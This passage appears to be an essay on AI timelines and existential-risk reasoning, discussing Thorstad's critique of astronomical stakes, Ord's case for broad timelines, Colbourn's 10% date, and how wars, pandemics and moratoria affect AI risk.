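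A government can avoid some of this cost by preparing a policy before deciding whether to use it. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, says society may need "the option to buy time". Developing ways to verify a pause costs far less than pausing, so a much lower probability of transformative AI arriving is enough to justify it.

### Thorstad's criticism of the stakes

Some arguments for urgency are based on the number of people who might ever live. Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth had a population of one billion for the next billion years, 10¹⁶ people would live in that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives.

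Thorstad objects that those people will exist only if humanity also survives every later century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. People today can reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk in later ones.

If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity will survive an average of (1 − r)/r more centuries. That is 99 centuries at a risk of 1%, but only four at 20%, which is about what many people who worry about extinction expect for this century. Thorstad applied this reasoning to a $250 billion program to prevent biological disasters. Under the most favorable published model, the program cost at most $5 per year of life saved. If the risk is 20% in every century and the program reduces only this century's risk, the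 cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life saved.

Wars and pandemics thus weaken the most ambitious calculations in two ways. A forecaster who thinks civilization is likely to end for a reason other than AI should put more probability on AI never arriving and expect a shorter future for the people she saves from AI. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and pandemics add up to about 3.4% for this century. If those risks stayed at that level, humanity could expect about 28 more centuries even with no danger from AI.

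*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the risk might fall almost to zero, perhaps because very advanced AI makes civilization secure. If there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance of surviving until then, the astronomical value of preventing extinction falls a hundredfold but is still enormous. A commenter answered that this makes the argument depend on further claims about technology, which people who doubt superintelligence won't accept. If AI is the only route to lasting safety and transformative AI never arrives, preventing a pandemic is also less valuable, because the survivors would remain in danger.

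The urgency arguments can do without these sums. The comparison with bed nets counted only people alive today, and Thorstad's criticism doesn't affect it.

### Spreading effort across dates

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be planning too heavily around it.

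One of Ord's examples is writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real influence. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This figure is slightly too high, because it includes the chance that transformative AI never arrives, in which case a book about preparing for it is little use. Since up to a tenth of Ord's probability could be for "never", the right figure is between 70% and 80%. A book that would otherwise be worth twice as much as the best quick project is still worth more than that project. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

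Ord told Wiblin (2026) that there would be no point in Europe starting its own AI project if transformative AI were two years away, but that it could be the most important thing to do if there were ten years left. In his view, people can specialize instead of each preparing for every date, as long as they don't all bet on the same one.

One critic replied that most people should focus on early arrival. He gave a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and argued that early arrival is more dangerous, more neglected and easier to plan for. He also thought that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less true. Another reader objected that AI companies use belief in early arrival to justify racing ahead, which does harm whether AI arrives early or late. A third doubted that specialists are hedging enough, because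 much of their research would need years to take effect and too few of them are trying to delay AI.

Allowing for disruption slightly favors Ord. The critic's 50% would fall to about 47% at the 2.6% yearly risk implied by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' factors for war, pandemics and depressions.

Forethought's research note, which presents its estimates as rough, finds that researchers who can start at once probably do the most good if AI arrives in about two years, and funders if it arrives closer to ten, because money takes time to spend well. The field could also grow over the longer period. If its resources grew by 10% to 25% a year, they would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years, and a 1% yearly risk that AI is permanently prevented would reduce the value of that growth by only 9%. But governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then too, so each extra dollar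 would achieve less.

### Colbourn's 10% date

In *AI Risk timelines* (2026), Colbourn proposes headlining the date by which AI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median date, and treating it as the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence. Colbourn put that date at 2026, based on several prediction sites. Colbourn argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more to prepare than it is for AI.

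Disruption and "never" barely move the date by which transformative AI has a 10% chance of having arrived. Suppose that, if it ever arrives, it has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year. Raising the probability of "never" from 5% to 30% then delays the median by five years but the 10% date by only five months. Wars and bans that build up over decades would delay the 10% date even less.

Commenters pointed out that some forecasts behind the 2026 date were about modest tests, such as solving school mathematics problems and finishing a video game. They doubted that an AI able to pass them would be dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system would have to pass all the tests, and that such a system could also automate AI research.

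A more general weakness is that most 10% dates will pass without AI arriving, even if the forecasts are correct. A forecaster who correctly gives AI a 10% chance each year has a 59% chance of seeing five years go by without it, and by then the public may have stopped listening. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that when AI doesn't arrive early, people will look back and think the chance was always close to zero.

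A 10% threshold also doesn't suit every decision. The pause in the earlier example was worthwhile only if the chance of arrival was at least 25%, while a small precaution might be worth taking at 1%. The 10% date shows how soon people might need to be ready, but someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project also needs to know how likely AI is to take longer than that to arrive.

### Disruptions worth preventing

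Most people would want to prevent a war or a pandemic even if it had no effect on AI. Thorstad adds that, with the world's population expected to shrink, wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

Such a disaster could also make AI more dangerous when it arrives. Forethought worries that a catastrophe that killed billions would leave the survivors less democratic, less open-minded and less cooperative. Even a smaller war could have some of this effect. A treaty that delays AI by two years gives safety researchers two more years to work, but if the same delay comes from a war between the United States and China, the researchers may lose their funding and the two governments are unlikely to agree on safety rules.

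Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives in peacetime and a 20% chance if it arrives after a great-power war. If the chance of such a war coming first is 20%, the overall risk from AI is 12%. Halving the chance of war lowers that risk to 11%, in addition to any lives saved by avoiding the war itself. People who work to prevent a war over Taiwan may therefore be reducing the risk from AI, even though a war might have delayed AI.

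Delay also adds risk, because other catastrophes can happen while the world waits. Forethought suspects that the years just before superintelligence are unusually dangerous, since early AI could make engineered pandemics easier and rivalry could lead to war. At the 0.035% yearly risk implied by Ord's estimates, a ten-year delay adds about a third of a percentage point to the risk of an existential catastrophe. The delay still reduces total risk if it lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. If the yearly risk were three times as high, the added risk would roughly cancel out that reduction.

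A moratorium could also make the race that follows it more dangerous. Ord told Wiblin that it might leave many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it ends. But it might also become normal, discourage speculative investment and grow easier to maintain. To stop developers from stockpiling chips in the meantime, Ord suggested extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.
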